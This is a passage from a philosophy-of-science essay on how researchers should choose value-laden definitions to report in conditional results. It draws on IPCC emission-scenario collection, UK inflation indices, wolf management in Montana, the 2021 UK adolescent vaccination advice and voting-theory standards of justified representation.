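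As with filtering, the test can rule out a reason for a definition without ruling out the definition itself. For example, one proposal would count fetal deaths in the burden of disease in the same way as deaths soon after birth. If the only argument for it were that God gives each fetus a soul, an adviser could not use that definition. But someone could also support it because similar medical care prevents deaths just before and just after birth.

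The test is less helpful for well-being, because an adviser who applied it strictly could be left with very few definitions. It clearly rules out basing advice on the view that well-being is knowledge of God, but it might also rule out defining well-being as a favorable balance of emotions, if supporters present that definition as the truth about the good life. Life satisfaction may do better, since an adviser can defend it as respecting each citizen's own judgment.

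Badano's argument also seems weaker for conditional results. Badano wants to stop governments from basing decisions on values that many citizens can't accept, but researchers can state what follows from a religious definition without endorsing it. Badano asks advisers to work out only one line of reasoning from acceptable values, since several would take too much time. The time needed is a fair concern for all the judgments in a large assessment, but less so for a handful of definitions. Researchers who are not advising a government don't have to pass the test, although Badano wants them to disclose their value judgments so that advisers can check them.

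Badano objects that filtering makes the public's actual opinions a "spare wheel", a phrase from the philosopher Jonathan Quong, because the moral limits alone determine the result. The objection matters less for a list of candidate definitions, since many will pass the filter and people's opinions can still help authors choose among them.

### Who may rule a definition out

Schroeder does not want individual scientists to decide what counts as racist or sexist, because their views differ too much. Schroeder prefers that scientific societies find out what the public values in important cases, and they could perhaps handle exclusions too. *Too much democracy in democratic science?* (2023), a reply on the website Mapping Ignorance, argues that scientists have often been worse than the public at seeing which values fit with democracy. It suggests supervision by political or legal experts.

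Badano gives the job to the advisers. Those who work closely with one government would use its conception of justice, if that passes the test, while those who write reports for many readers could use their own. The first arrangement is more democratic, but it would let a government influence which definitions its critics see.

Wrongly excluding a definition is usually worse than wrongly including one, because an extra definition takes little time to read and a missing one may be the one readers care about. Authors can reasonably remove near-copies and bad measures themselves if they explain why. To exclude a definition on moral grounds, they should have to convince someone with no stake in the result. Linde and colleagues recommend that multiverse analyses use registered reports, in which outside experts review the plan before anyone runs the analysis and can reject some of the options. The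 same experts could check moral exclusions, provided they can also restore excluded definitions.

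## Taking the alternatives from published work

The simplest way to choose definitions is to take them from work others have published. An author can do this in at least three ways: by reporting every definition that someone has defended in print, the few that researchers use most often, or one from each school of thought.

The versions can lead to different reports. Suppose 100 published studies have measured child poverty (these figures are invented too). Sixty used definition A, an income below 60 percent of the median, and 25 used B, an income below 50 percent of the median. Ten used C, the fixed basket of goods, four used D, going without things like warm clothes, and one used E, the child's own report. If each definition has a published defense, the first version reports all five, and the change in child poverty ranges from −4 to +1 percentage points. Reporting only the two most used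 definitions gives −4 and −3, which looks like agreement. An author who wanted one definition per school would probably group A with B and report A, C, D and E, so the results would again range from a fall to a rise.

A literature search takes little work, is easy to check, and keeps authors from making up a definition that gives a convenient result. They still choose the journals, years and search terms, and decide what counts as a school, so they should settle these before they see any results.

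Researchers can use a definition without defending it. Alexandrova observed that many psychologists use whatever conception of well-being came with the questionnaire they inherited. Sixty studies may rest on one argument made decades ago, or on none. An author who requires a published defense, instead of just counting studies, has to look for that argument.

### How the IPCC collects emission scenarios

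Climate policy offers a large-scale example of something close to this criterion. Working Group III of the IPCC, which assesses ways to cut emissions, collects emission scenarios from research teams around the world. Each scenario describes how the world's economy, energy use and greenhouse gas emissions might develop, usually up to 2100. The teams produce them with integrated assessment models, which link simplified models of the economy and the climate and typically look for the cheapest way to meet a given climate target.

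A scenario does a similar job to a definition in a conditional result. "If population, growth and policy follow this path, emissions must peak by 2025" has the same form as "if poverty means D, it did not fall". In both cases, someone has to choose which conditions to report, and some of those conditions depend on values. However, events can show that a scenario was wrong, which can't happen to a definition. A new scenario also needs a suitable model, while a new definition may need only a few lines of code.

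The IPCC used to commission its own scenarios, including forty for a special report in 2000. Nappo writes in *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble* (2026) that critics at a 2005 workshop saw a potential conflict of interest in the IPCC both creating and assessing scenarios, especially as many modelers also worked on its reports. The IPCC then handed the work to the research community. Many of the same people carried on, according to *Scenarios* (2022), a chapter on the history of the process. Two of the three founders of the modelers' new consortium had helped write the 2000 scenarios.

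For the Sixth Assessment Report, published in 2022, any team could submit scenarios. According to IIASA, the research institute in Austria that hosts the database, the main condition was that the scenario appear in a peer-reviewed article accepted by October 11, 2021, or in a report that the IPCC recognized. Working Group III then did minimal vetting, checking that each scenario included certain basic quantities and roughly matched the historical record on emissions and energy. It set no limit on how many scenarios could come from one model.

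Working Group I, which assesses the physical science, is much stricter. It accepts only certain types of simulation from each climate model, partly to stop any one model from dominating.

Working Group III has looser rules because the IPCC is supposed to be relevant to policy without favoring any policy. If the working group admits everything that passes a basic check, it doesn't have to decide whose futures deserve attention or which questions modelers should ask.

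Kikstra (2022) reports that the call stayed open for 22 months and brought in 2,266 global scenarios. About three quarters passed the vetting, and 1,202 also met the requirements for the climate assessment.

A few models supplied most of them. Riahi, Clarke and colleagues, in *Mitigation benchmarks from the 2025 community update of global emissions pathways*, list 1,256 scenarios from the Sixth Assessment Report that are now in a newer database:

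| Model family | Scenarios | Share |
|---|---|---|
| REMIND | 297 | 24% |
| MESSAGE | 268 | 21% |
| IMAGE | 143 | 11% |
| WITCH | 131 | 10% |
| POLES | 114 | 9% |
| Eight other families | 303 | 24% |

Two of the thirteen families account for 45 percent of the scenarios, and five account for about three quarters. MERGE-ETL contributes the fewest, with one. These numbers depend on how many runs each team published and submitted, and do not measure which model is better.

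### What the open call achieves

Nappo argues that the collection has been very useful despite this imbalance. It puts results from many models into one format, so other experts can compare and inspect them. It also supports some strong conclusions, such as one that the report's summary for policymakers presented as a key finding: emissions peak no later than 2025 in every scenario that limits warming to 1.5°C. Many teams had looked for workable routes to 1.5°C, including routes with delayed action, and none found one with a later peak. They also couldn't adjust their results to match the rest of the collection, because the full database stayed closed until the assessment was over.

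Policymakers can also conclude from the differences among the scenarios that they have some freedom in how to cut emissions. Some scenarios meet the temperature goals mostly with renewable energy, while others rely on changes in behavior or on burning biomass and storing the carbon.

Nappo says that neither the average scenario nor the range covered by the middle half of the scenarios can be read as a probability, because the models share parts of their design and some produced far more scenarios than others. Such figures only describe what researchers have published, as do counts of published definitions.

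The finding about 2025 is also weak because a single new scenario could overturn it and the set leaves out failed attempts. When modelers start from pessimistic assumptions, their models often can't reach a low temperature, and those runs are less likely to end up in the database. The ambitious scenarios that remain tend to have optimistic assumptions. Working Group III has tried to correct for this by scoring how unprecedented the changes in each scenario would be. A literature search for definitions will also tend to miss failed attempts if researchers tend not to publish results under definitions that "didn't work".

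The open call also doesn't decide what most readers see. Nobody can read 1,202 scenarios, so the report's authors picked five to illustrate different ways of cutting emissions and two to show what happens with weaker policies. They chose them largely on qualitative criteria, such as relevance to other chapters. The published positions criterion therefore gave them a list of candidates, but they still had to use their own judgment to choose which ones to report.

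### Missing variety

Most teams build their scenarios on one of five shared storylines about how society might develop. The storylines describe a turn toward sustainability, a middle road, rivalry between regions, deep inequality, and rapid development powered by fossil fuels. About 90 percent of the scenarios in the Sixth Assessment Report use the middle road.

Nappo calls this problem "missing variety". It affects even basic inputs like population. The middle half of the scenarios clusters around slightly more than 9 billion people in 2100, while the United Nations' 2019 median projection was nearly 11 billion.

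The collection became lopsided without anyone planning it, through choices that were reasonable for each team. Modelers probably saw the middle road as the most plausible storyline, and it is easier to reach a low temperature from there than from a world of regional rivalry.

Nappo thinks the main conclusions still hold. Even in the middle-road storyline, the world would warm by 2.1 to 3.9°C without new climate policy, so the case for rapid action doesn't depend on the gloomier storylines. But a government that wants to know which policies would still work in a divided world gets much less help. Nuclear power, for example, needs a lot of money up front and international cooperation, so a strategy built on it might do badly if regions stopped cooperating.

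### Scenarios that all assume growth

Choosing more evenly among the five storylines would not help with an assumption they all share. El Skaf (2025), in *Post-Growth and the Lack of Diversity in the Scenario Framework*, points out that the world economy keeps growing until 2100 in all five, in rich and poor countries alike. Modelers generally take the growth path from the storyline and calibrate their models so that climate policy barely changes it. In one set of middle-road scenarios, climate policy lowers GDP in 2100 by 0.2 to 1.4 percent.

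El Skaf argues that this restricts policymakers' options in a value-laden way. Economic growth and emissions have historically risen together, so a scenario with continued growth can keep warming below 1.5 or 2°C only if people remove huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air, or if emissions fall quickly while the economy expands. If both fail and nobody has worked out an alternative, the world could be stuck with high warming. El Skaf concludes that caution requires modelers to explore futures in which rich countries stop pursuing growth, and that this will take a new storyline.

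Values matter here because people disagree about what growth is for. Someone who treats income as a good measure of well-being will want any acceptable scenario to protect income. Post-growth researchers prefer to measure well-being with social and environmental indicators, and think rich countries could do well on these without growing. Under Edenhofer and Kowarsch's mapmaker model, the map should include pathways that reflect each side of this dispute. If every pathway includes growth, policymakers won't learn that there are alternatives.

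The storylines also make slow growth look worse than it might be. Slow growth appears only in the worlds of regional rivalry and deep inequality, where cutting emissions or adapting to climate change is hard for other reasons, so readers can't tell whether slow growth or the conflict that comes with it causes the trouble.

The scenarios are meant to show what could happen under different choices, not to predict what will happen, so calling growth a forecast rather than a value is not a good reason to assume it. Economies have grown for a long time, and most governments want that to continue, but the storylines already include some very unusual worlds. The Sixth Assessment Report itself acknowledged that futures outside the usual range, including economic decline, "have some plausibility".

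A better reply is that nobody excluded these scenarios. The open call was meant to welcome a wide variety of work, but the Sixth Assessment Report explains that degrowth scenarios, "with a few exceptions, were not submitted to the database". Nappo makes a similar point about unconventional economic models in general. Building them takes money, theory and experts, and a shortage of these would affect any way of collecting scenarios.

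There are technical obstacles too. Existing models represent how economies work now, and an economy that had stopped growing might work quite differently. GDP is also tied to other inputs, such as education and population, so modelers can't change it on its own.

Nappo seems right that the rules of the call are not to blame. But an open call can only collect what someone had the means to produce, and policymakers still end up with a collection in which growth is never in question. Pachauri, Brutschin and colleagues, who mostly build or use these models themselves, write in *Advancing representations of equity and justice in climate mitigation futures* (2026) that modeling groups are still mainly in Europe, North America and Japan, that continuous growth often goes unchallenged, and that funding can favor certain technological assumptions. Braunreiter, van Beek and colleagues note in *Transformative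 pathways* (2021) that modelers also tend to explore futures they expect policymakers to care about. El Skaf warns that this can become circular, with experts considering post-growth futures implausible because nobody has modeled them properly, and nobody modeling them because they seem implausible.

Some researchers have started to fill the gap. El Skaf describes a 2023 study in which Li and colleagues removed the fixed growth path from the MESSAGE model. They also replaced the assumption that more consumption always makes people better off with one in which the benefit peaks at some level. The economy shrinks in some of the resulting scenarios. Li and colleagues said they had captured only some aspects of degrowth. Kikstra and others extended the approach in 2024 and concluded that no available model was fully suited to the task. That year, Wood and colleagues drafted a post-growth storyline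 for modelers to use in the next IPCC report. *Multiple pathways towards sustainable development goals and climate targets* (Soergel, 2024) covers market-driven "green growth" alongside other strategies.

However, the older framework is still in use. Seven teams have based their scenarios for the next round of climate modeling on the shared storylines, with updated economic and population figures, according to IIASA.

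Another neglected issue, besides growth, is how the burden of cutting emissions is shared. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Climate Justice and Equitable Futures* (2025) criticizes scenarios in which the poorest regions bear the highest burden of near-term emissions cuts. A model that minimizes total cost can easily produce this, because it doesn't account for who pays. The brief includes an alternative with much better outcomes for developing countries, so at least some of the missing positions can be modeled.

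### Two ways to reform the collection

Nappo compares two reforms that past IPCC authors have proposed. One is a structured ensemble, which the climate researcher Glen Peters and colleagues suggested in 2023. A central body would oversee several comparison projects. Reviewers would approve each project's research questions and rules before anyone submitted a scenario. The body could require a mix of models, storylines and climate targets, and one project could focus on fairness. Teams could still submit individual studies.

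Commissioning alternatives would address missing variety directly, but someone would have to choose the right questions and the right mix. The IPCC moved away from commissioning scenarios to avoid accusations of bias, and a powerful central body could revive those accusations.

The other proposal, which Anna Pirani and colleagues made in 2024, is a living database. Everyone could see the collection as it grew, and modelers could help check it, find gaps and submit scenarios to fill them. No central body would have to choose. But Nappo doubts that access alone would give teams enough reason to do the work. Teams could also tailor their submissions to what was already there, and their agreement is weaker evidence when they have seen one another's results.

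Nappo doesn't choose between them. The structured version looks better for definitions. The main drawback of a living database is the loss of independent agreement, which matters little here because a set of definitions was never independent evidence for anything. The bigger worry is that authors who can see the results as they come in will add definitions that suit them. Rules approved in advance prevent this.

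Modelers have adopted much of the living-database idea. The Scenario Compass Initiative's *Contribution to IPCC AR7* invites submissions to an open database that the next report's authors can use. The initiative is voluntary and separate from the IPCC. It releases scenarios publicly before the report comes out and may flag unsuitable ones but doesn't exclude them. Teams had to submit by September 29, 2026, to be considered for the first draft. In its *Call for scenario submissions to the Scenario Compass Initiative*, the modelers' consortium IAMC particularly encourages scenarios that differ from middle-of-the-road ones or explore equity and justice.

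The database's vetting shows how a reasonable quality check can reduce variety. Riahi and colleagues count 1,595 scenarios from 17 model families in the database, and 347 scenarios from eight families pass. Scenarios most often fail because their figure for coal use in 2025 was more than 25 percent off, which often just means the scenario is old. All 100 scenarios from the Brazilian model COFFEE fail, as do the two from Chinese projects. Failed scenarios stay in the database, but the default display leaves them out.

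### Correcting for habit, copies and gaps

An author who takes definitions from published work will run into the same problems on a smaller scale. A definition may be popular because of habit, or because a large, well-funded group uses it. The remedy is to give each school of thought one place, regardless of how often its definition appears. If each of the thirteen model families in the table counted equally, the combined share of REMIND and MESSAGE would drop from 45 to 15 percent.

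Giving schools equal places still requires someone to decide where one school ends and another begins. Authors can reduce their own influence on that decision by using a grouping from someone else's review article. If they can't find one, they should publish their own grouping before they calculate the results.

Near-copies are easier to deal with. For a 2018 special report, the IPCC left 13 almost identical scenarios from one group out of its emissions statistics but kept them for other purposes. Beath, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles*, replace such case-by-case decisions with a formula. Each scenario's weight is its relevance times its quality, divided by a number that increases with the scenario's similarity to others.

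Adjusting for similarity in the Sixth Assessment Report's scenarios reduced the dominance of large model families by only 8 to 9 percent on a standard index. But one result changed a lot. The median year for reaching net-zero greenhouse gas emissions moved from 2098 to 2088 among the 97 scenarios that keep warming to about 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. Among the 50 of these that reach net zero this century, it moved only from 2071 to 2068.

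Weighting still involves judgment, because researchers have to decide which features make two scenarios similar. Beath and colleagues compare results such as emissions, energy use and GDP. Authors weighting definitions should instead compare what the definitions measure. Defining poverty as low income and defining it as going without things might give the same figure in one study, but people hold those two views for different reasons, and both groups would want to know that the figures match.

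No formula can correct for a scenario or definition that nobody has published, because it has no weight to increase. Authors have to look for these missing positions. They can invite critics to propose definitions, search outside academic journals, and accept a definition that someone has defended but never used in a study. The *Open letter on projected futures in the context of sustainable development*, from the IPCC AR7 WGIII Chapter 3 authors, similarly asks for qualitative futures as well as quantitative ones, which allows for positions that nobody has modeled yet.

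Adding a missing definition usually takes less work than building a climate model, so authors who already have the data can't easily cite a lack of resources as a reason to omit it. Sometimes, though, the data don't exist. If no survey has recorded whether children have warm clothes, nobody can report a result under D, however good the case for it. The authors can at least name the definition and say what data it would need.

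Each of these additions gives authors back some of the discretion that the criterion was supposed to remove. An author who is free to add neglected definitions can search harder for ones that give a welcome answer. It therefore helps to mark which definitions came from the literature search and which the authors added afterwards, with a reason for each addition. Readers who distrust the additions can then look at the results from the published definitions alone.

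## Representing the people affected

Published definitions reflect what researchers have thought worth measuring, which may not be what matters most to the people they study. An author using the representation criterion chooses definitions based on what those people value. The author then has to decide whose values count and what to do when they conflict.

### Democratic values in the headline

Schroeder proposes that scientists base the results in the abstract, the executive summary and the first part of the analysis on "democratic values", meaning the values of the public or its representatives. They could then add a clearly marked alternative analysis, perhaps in an appendix, based on other values, such as their own or those of the sponsoring agency.

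Opinion surveys, referendums or citizens' deliberation exercises could show what the public values, subject to the filtering and laundering described earlier. Sometimes a rough idea of those values is enough. When tobacco companies kept insisting that nobody had proved smoking causes lung cancer, they were clearly demanding much stronger proof than the public would have wanted.

The rule's main attraction is that readers wouldn't have to study a paper's methods to know whose values it reflects. Scientists working for industry and for environmental groups should also reach roughly the same headline result, and sponsors couldn't pick an unusual definition to get the answer they want. But this requires scientists to enforce the rule on one another, as they do with rules against faking data.

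Schroeder argues that people whose values lose out still have some reason to accept the result, because their values went into the process, as a losing voter's ballot goes into an election. This argument works better for public decisions than for private ones. Suppose a pesticide counts as safe in a study based on democratic values, but Sally worries about health risks far more than most people do. She should accept that the government may allow it, but she can reasonably want to know whether it would count as safe by her own standard before she uses it in her garden.

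Schroeder hopes that scientists who share Sally's values will publish that result. This is a weak guarantee, since the alternative analysis is optional and, as Schroeder admits, scientists are a rather homogeneous group.

The public may also be split into two camps, and Schroeder says that then "we might say that there are two democratic values". A study would then naturally have two headline results. If half the public thinks child poverty means low income and half thinks it means going without things, the abstract in the earlier example would report a fall of 4 percentage points under definition A and no change under D. Averaging them would give a fall of 2 points, which isn't the result under either camp's definition.

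Schroeder leaves open which public should count when research crosses borders. This is a serious gap for research like the 1996 disease study, which had no single electorate to consult.

### Split publics and excluded groups

Le Bihan (2023), in *How to Not Secure Public Trust in Science*, argues that democratic values can't earn everyone's trust. To trust scientific advice, people need to believe that it serves their interests and that the scientists know their subject. The losing side in a divided society has no good reason to believe that the advice serves its interests.

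Le Bihan uses the example of wolf management around Yellowstone National Park. Many hunters and ranchers see wolves as rivals for game and a danger to cattle. Wolf watchers see them as individuals that deserve protection, and their visits support an industry worth more than $82 million a year. In 2021 Montana's elected legislature ordered a cut in the wolf population to a level that would still support at least 15 breeding pairs. The state's wildlife commission, whose members the elected governor nominates, took this to mean about 150 wolves. It allowed neck snares, bait and, on private land, night hunting with blinding lights. Hunters then killed a disproportionate number of park wolves, which were used to people and had wandered outside the park.

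The population models behind these decisions treated wolves as interchangeable, so killing a healthy pack leader counted the same as killing a sickly, low-ranking animal. That approach suits people who want to manage wolves as game. Wolf advocates could take part in public hearings, but Le Bihan thinks they were still justified in distrusting advice based on their opponents' values.

Reporting two sets of democratic values, an option that Le Bihan does not discuss, would help here. Scientists could report how many wolves hunters can kill without missing the state's target, and how many packs would lose a breeding adult. Montana would still have to set one hunting quota, and the advocates could still fail to get the one they want, but they would have figures relevant to their concerns.

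This doesn't help a group too small to form one of the two camps. The US government created the National Bison Range in 1908 on land it had illegally taken from the Flathead Reservation in Montana. By the tribes' oral accounts, their people had helped save the bison in the 1870s by bringing a few orphaned calves over the mountains, but the government kept tribal members from working on the range. Its fences reflected the idea that people should conserve nature by keeping it apart from where they live, while the tribes saw people and nature as entangled. The agency in charge answered to Congress and consulted the public, yet the tribes regained a role in managing the range only after a law passed in 2020.

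Schroeder answers that democracy rests on the equal worth of citizens, which can require more than giving each person one vote. Scientists may sometimes have to give extra weight to the values of a group that the majority has excluded, or even treat them as equal to the majority's. Le Bihan objects that Schroeder doesn't explain how to do this or why the majority would agree to it. Le Bihan also doubts that anyone can reliably filter out prejudiced values, because people rarely state such motives openly and can usually offer a respectable reason instead.

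Giving extra weight to the people affected seems easier to defend in a list of results than in a vote. Adding a line for the tribes' definition of successful conservation leaves only a little less space for the majority's definition.

A simpler way to give the tribes more influence is to consult a smaller public. Ohnesorge (2025), in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, distinguishes wide scoping, which uses the values of the general public, from narrow scoping, which gives priority to the people who use a measure or are described by it. Schroeder prefers wide scoping because tailoring research to particular groups could undermine public trust. That concern is strongest for the headline result, so an author could use wide scoping for that result and narrow scoping to choose the alternatives.

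Hilligardt, in *Science as Public Service*, questions whether the public has to approve each value judgment. Civil servants interpret vague instructions and balance conflicting aims every day without a vote on each decision. Hilligardt argues that their work is legitimate if their institution does the job it was given, keeps to the principles of public service and has suitable limits on its power. The same could be true of publicly funded science. On this view, a public research institute could report the tribes' definition even if most voters didn't care about it, but its scientists would still need a reason to choose that definition over others.

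### Results for people who lose the vote

In *Social Science, Policy and Democracy*, Thoma gives such a reason with a story about a family holiday. One child wants to be in or near water, while the child's brothers care almost only about ice cream. Their parents promise to let the children choose democratically and give them a dossier on the possible destinations. The dossier has a long chapter on ice cream and nothing about beaches, boats or swimming. The brothers compare shop density and flavors, the child who wants water has little to add, and the family picks the place with the best ice cream.

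The child can complain that the parents biased the choice. Suppose the parents instead let the children agree on the family's priorities first, and promise a dossier that matches. The children fairly choose ice cream, so the original dossier was the right one. Thoma thinks the child still has a valid complaint. Without knowing how well each place serves the child's own goals, the child can't suggest a compromise or team up with someone who likes the same place for a different reason. For example, if two towns have equally good ice cream and only one is on a lake, the dossier won't show the children that difference.

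Thoma concludes that what a group should prioritize is a separate question from what someone should measure before the group decides. Governments use official statistics to guide policy, but citizens also use them to argue about policy and to judge the government afterwards. A fair vote can settle which values guide policy. If it also settles what statisticians measure, only the winners will have data to support their arguments in the next debate, and the losers will have to rely on anecdotes. Thoma calls this epistemic inequality, meaning that some citizens have less access than others to knowledge they can use.

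Thoma argues that this is bad on every major theory of democracy. If democracy is valuable because it treats citizens as equals, the problem is that one side has more power to persuade. If governments owe everyone a justification, they fail to give one to people who can't see how a policy affects what they care about. And if the point of democracy is to make good decisions, it loses the contributions of people who can't take part fully in the debate.

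The problem is also unlikely to correct itself. Governments and the media get used to an indicator like GDP and keep it even when public opinion changes. People whose values it leaves out may not realize that alternatives exist, and a campaign group usually can't afford to collect as much price data as a national statistics office does.

The main UK Consumer Price Index, from the Office for National Statistics, weights households in proportion to their spending. Suppose one household spends £1,000 a month and its prices rise by 10 percent, while another spends £4,000 and its prices rise by 5 percent. Their average inflation is 6 percent when weighted by spending and 7.5 percent when both households count equally.

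Anti-poverty campaigners complained that the main index understated price rises for the poorest households. In 2022 the office announced new indices that count every household equally, and another that tracks the prices of the cheapest versions of common items in major supermarkets. It kept the main index, so people who preferred it could still use it.

Schroeder's and Thoma's views are easier to combine than they may seem, because Schroeder's proposal is mainly about which result comes first and Thoma's argument is about which others should be available. But Schroeder only permits the alternative analysis, while on Thoma's argument social science owes it to the people who were outvoted.

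### How many measures are enough

Thoma doesn't say how many measures to report. Perfect equality would require measures that fit everyone's values, but Thoma accepts that people couldn't use that many. The practical goal is therefore to report as many as people can understand and use to make choices.

One way to do this is a dashboard, which shows several measures without combining them. New Zealand's covers twelve areas of life, including health, housing and cultural identity. Another is an index that users can adjust, such as the OECD's Better Life Index, which compares countries on eleven components. Visitors to its website set the weight of each component with a slider. They can express a huge number of different priorities this way, but someone whose main concern isn't one of the eleven can't express it. Users also get little guidance on which weights would match their values.

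Extra measures can create a new inequality, because people with more time and education will get more out of them. To address this, Thoma suggests well-designed websites and public education. Thoma accepts that a government body may sometimes need to stick to one measure for consistency. A health agency shouldn't change how it counts healthy years from one decision to the next without a good reason.

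Having several measures also lets people pick whichever suits them. A business could cite a low inflation index when it sets wages and a high one when it sets prices. Thoma replies that others can easily catch this if everyone has access to the same figures. That may be optimistic, since a worker negotiating a raise may not know a second index exists.

Political opponents could also end up trusting only their own side's numbers. Thoma thinks a shared dashboard reduces this risk because people can accept a figure as correct for a given set of values even if they reject those values. Conditional results have the same advantage.

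Thoma's demand applies to social science as a whole, so a single paper need not serve every reader. Individual teams may follow their own values if other teams fill the gaps. A paper that reports two definitions of poverty is therefore not unfair if other studies cover the rest. Authors have a stronger duty to report more when nobody else can use their data.

### Letting people write the definition

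The people affected can help write a new definition instead of choosing among existing ones. Alexandrova and the social scientist Mark Fabian tried this with a UK anti-poverty charity. According to Ohnesorge, both the charity's employees and the people it helps took part. The people it helps had a direct say in defining well-being and helped choose the questions for measuring it. The result was a concept of "thriving" designed for the charity's work, so the charity didn't have to rely on a definition that came with someone else's questionnaire.

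Participants in this kind of project are supposed to settle disagreements through discussion, and the researchers then defer to the outcome on questions of value. A similar project with a Canadian mental health provider added a way to correct mistakes. Scientists, staff and participants discuss the value judgments together and revise them once they see how the service is working.

Thoma thinks it is realistic to expect people connected with one charity to agree on what thriving means for its purposes, but not to expect this of a whole country. A co-produced definition is therefore a strong candidate for a study of the people who helped write it, but in a national study it should probably be one of several. The discussions used to write the definition also need care, because people who depend on a charity may hesitate to contradict its staff.

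Ohnesorge raises a different objection, that a definition people care about may be impossible to turn into a proper quantity. Early earthquake scales ranked the shaking at each place by its effects, from seismograph readings to "general panic" and great disaster. Scientists often designed these intensity scales with people in earthquake regions, who also sent in reports. The resulting maps showed where the risks were greatest. But nobody could show that the step from level 3 to level 5 was as large as the one from 7 to 9, so subtracting one level from another made little sense.

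Charles Richter's magnitude scale of 1935 relied on instruments instead. Both his scale and the later moment scale give each earthquake one number, and the moment scale ties that number to what happens at the source. Seismologists could now compare earthquakes around the world precisely, but residents could learn little from a single number about the danger where they lived. Ohnesorge suspects that successful measurement will often require scientists to set stakeholders' values aside in this way, and points out that nobody has shown that well-being scores pass the tests that the moment scale passes.

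This is a bigger problem for someone who wants one official measure than for an author who can report several. Seismologists went back to intensity scales this century because they needed them to reduce earthquake risk. But the objection limits what authors can claim. If a co-produced well-being score only ranks people, a study can report that more people's scores rose than fell, but not that well-being rose by 20 percent.

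### Separate panels or a joint one

Governments often hear about people's interests from experts rather than from the people themselves, so the design of expert panels affects which definitions governments see. Stephen John wants several separate panels, each combining its own facts and values into a recommendation. Bschir and Lohse prefer their own proposal, a joint panel whose members debate before offering several options.

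John would keep the panels apart because values are built into the methods of each discipline, often without anyone noticing. Experts who have to replace those values with shared ones may also lose some of their expertise. Disciplines also use different measures and standards of evidence, which makes their findings hard to merge. John would leave the choice between the panels' proposals to politicians.

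Bschir and Lohse reply that separate panels may not be working on the same problem. John compares the panels to the blind men in the fable who each touch a different part of one elephant. Bschir and Lohse think a crisis like a pandemic is more like an octopus, which changes shape with its surroundings. A medical panel may see a health emergency where social scientists see something different. Discussion can expose such assumptions. A short list of options is also less likely to overwhelm ministers or let them cherry-pick the evidence.

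Both sides discuss the UK's 2021 advice on vaccinating adolescents against Covid-19. The Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI, 2021) considered healthy children aged 12 to 15. It estimated that a million first doses would prevent about 87 hospital admissions and cause 3 to 17 cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. A million second doses would prevent about 6 admissions and cause 12 to 34 cases. The committee judged that the benefits slightly outweighed the known harms, but not by enough to justify offering the vaccine to everyone in the age group.

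The committee considered the effect on transmission and judged it uncertain and possibly small, although John, according to Bschir and Lohse, faults the committee for ignoring it. The committee did leave out the benefits to education, which it said were outside its remit, and suggested that the government ask the UK's chief medical officers about them. It also appealed to something like democratic values when it said that the British public cares more about safety than about benefits in childhood vaccination.

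Ministers followed the suggestion and, ten days after the committee's statement, received a second opinion, the UK Chief Medical Officers' *Universal vaccination of children and young people aged 12 to 15 years* (2021). The officers accepted the committee's figures but also considered the harm that disrupted schooling does to children's health, including their mental health. That added harm led them to recommend a first dose for everyone in the age group. The next day, Zahawi announced in *COVID-19 Vaccine Update* (2021) that the government would offer it.

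| Benefits counted | Who advised | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly the health of 12-to-15-year-olds | Joint Committee | No universal offer |
| The same, plus less disruption to their schooling | Chief medical officers | Offer everyone a first dose |
| The same, plus benefits to other age groups | Neither | None |

Two bodies gave separate advice under different definitions of "benefit", much as John proposes. But the committee's chair also sat on the officers' group, which kept the two from duplicating or contradicting each other's work. Because the bodies gave their advice separately, it was easy to see that the definition had changed the advice. A single panel that published only its final recommendation would have hidden this, although Bschir and Lohse's panel would avoid the problem by publishing several options.

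It seems best to let groups propose definitions separately and then criticize one another's proposals. Criticism can reveal duplicates and hidden assumptions, but no group should have to give up its definition to reach an agreement. Neither kind of panel guarantees that the people affected have a say, however, because a panel may include every relevant discipline but nobody whom the decision affects.

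### How large a group earns a place

Authors who ask people directly still need to know how many must favor a definition before it should be reported. Voting theory has a precise minimum standard called justified representation, which Haris Aziz and colleagues proposed in 2015 for electing committees. Each person approves as many options as they like. If there are n people and k places, then in any group of at least n/k people who all approve the same option, at least one person must approve something in the chosen set.

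With 100 people and four places, the threshold is 25. If a group of 40 agree on an option, representing only one of them does not meet the standard, because the other 39 are still a group of more than 25 who agree on an option. At least one of those 39 must be represented too, and the same argument applies until fewer than 25 are left unrepresented.

Plain vote counting, which gives the places to the options with the most approvals, can fail this standard badly. Suppose 60 of the 100 people approve the same four income-based definitions of poverty, and the other 40 approve only a definition based on going without things. The income definitions take all four places. Justified representation requires the author to give one of them to the definition the 40 approve.

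An author can always meet the standard, for example by picking the definition that the most people approve, setting those people aside, and repeating with everyone else. As long as 25 people who agree on a definition remain, each pick sets aside at least 25 people. Four such picks would set aside all 100, so no such group can be left after the fourth.

Another approach is to choose the set that covers the most people, where a person is covered if they approve at least one definition in the set. This always satisfies justified representation. If the set left out 25 people who agreed on a definition, its four definitions would cover at most 75 people. At least one of the four would then be the only approved choice for 18 people or fewer. Replacing it with the definition that the 25 share would cover more people, so the original set could not have covered the most.

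Maximum coverage would require the author to give the last place to a definition that five otherwise unrepresented people approve, even if 60 people wanted a second income definition. Justified representation lets the author choose either. Maximum coverage fits Thoma's argument better, since those five people would otherwise have no results in their own terms, but it can use scarce space on very unusual views.

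Both methods depend on which definitions people can vote for. If 40 people think poverty means going without certain things but each approves a slightly different list, they share no option and have no claim under justified representation. Authors should therefore merge nearly identical definitions before asking people to vote.

They should also fix the number of places in advance. A group of 30 has a claim when there are four places but not when there are three, because the threshold rises to just over 33. With only one place, a definition has a guaranteed claim only if all 100 people approve it, so the standard is almost no help in choosing the headline result.

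### People nobody asks

Any count of approvals leaves out people who can't take part, and future people are the clearest case. Stern and Nordhaus disagreed about how much future climate damage should count, but many of the people it will harm are too young to have an opinion or not yet born.

Children are easier to ask, but researchers often ask adults instead. The UK Chief Medical Officers consulted medical colleges, public health directors and data experts about vaccinating 12-to-15-year-olds. They wanted officials to communicate with children in a child-centered way, but their list of advisers included no organization of young people. Many 12-year-olds could have explained how much missing school mattered to them. In a study of child poverty, an author who asks only parents could easily drop definition E, the child's own report.

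Researchers can't ask animals what matters to them, so animals' interests count only as far as people care about them. Hunters and wolf watchers may both say they want a healthy wolf population, but they mean different things by it. Researchers can still report what happens to packs as well as to the total number of wolves, without waiting for a majority to request it.

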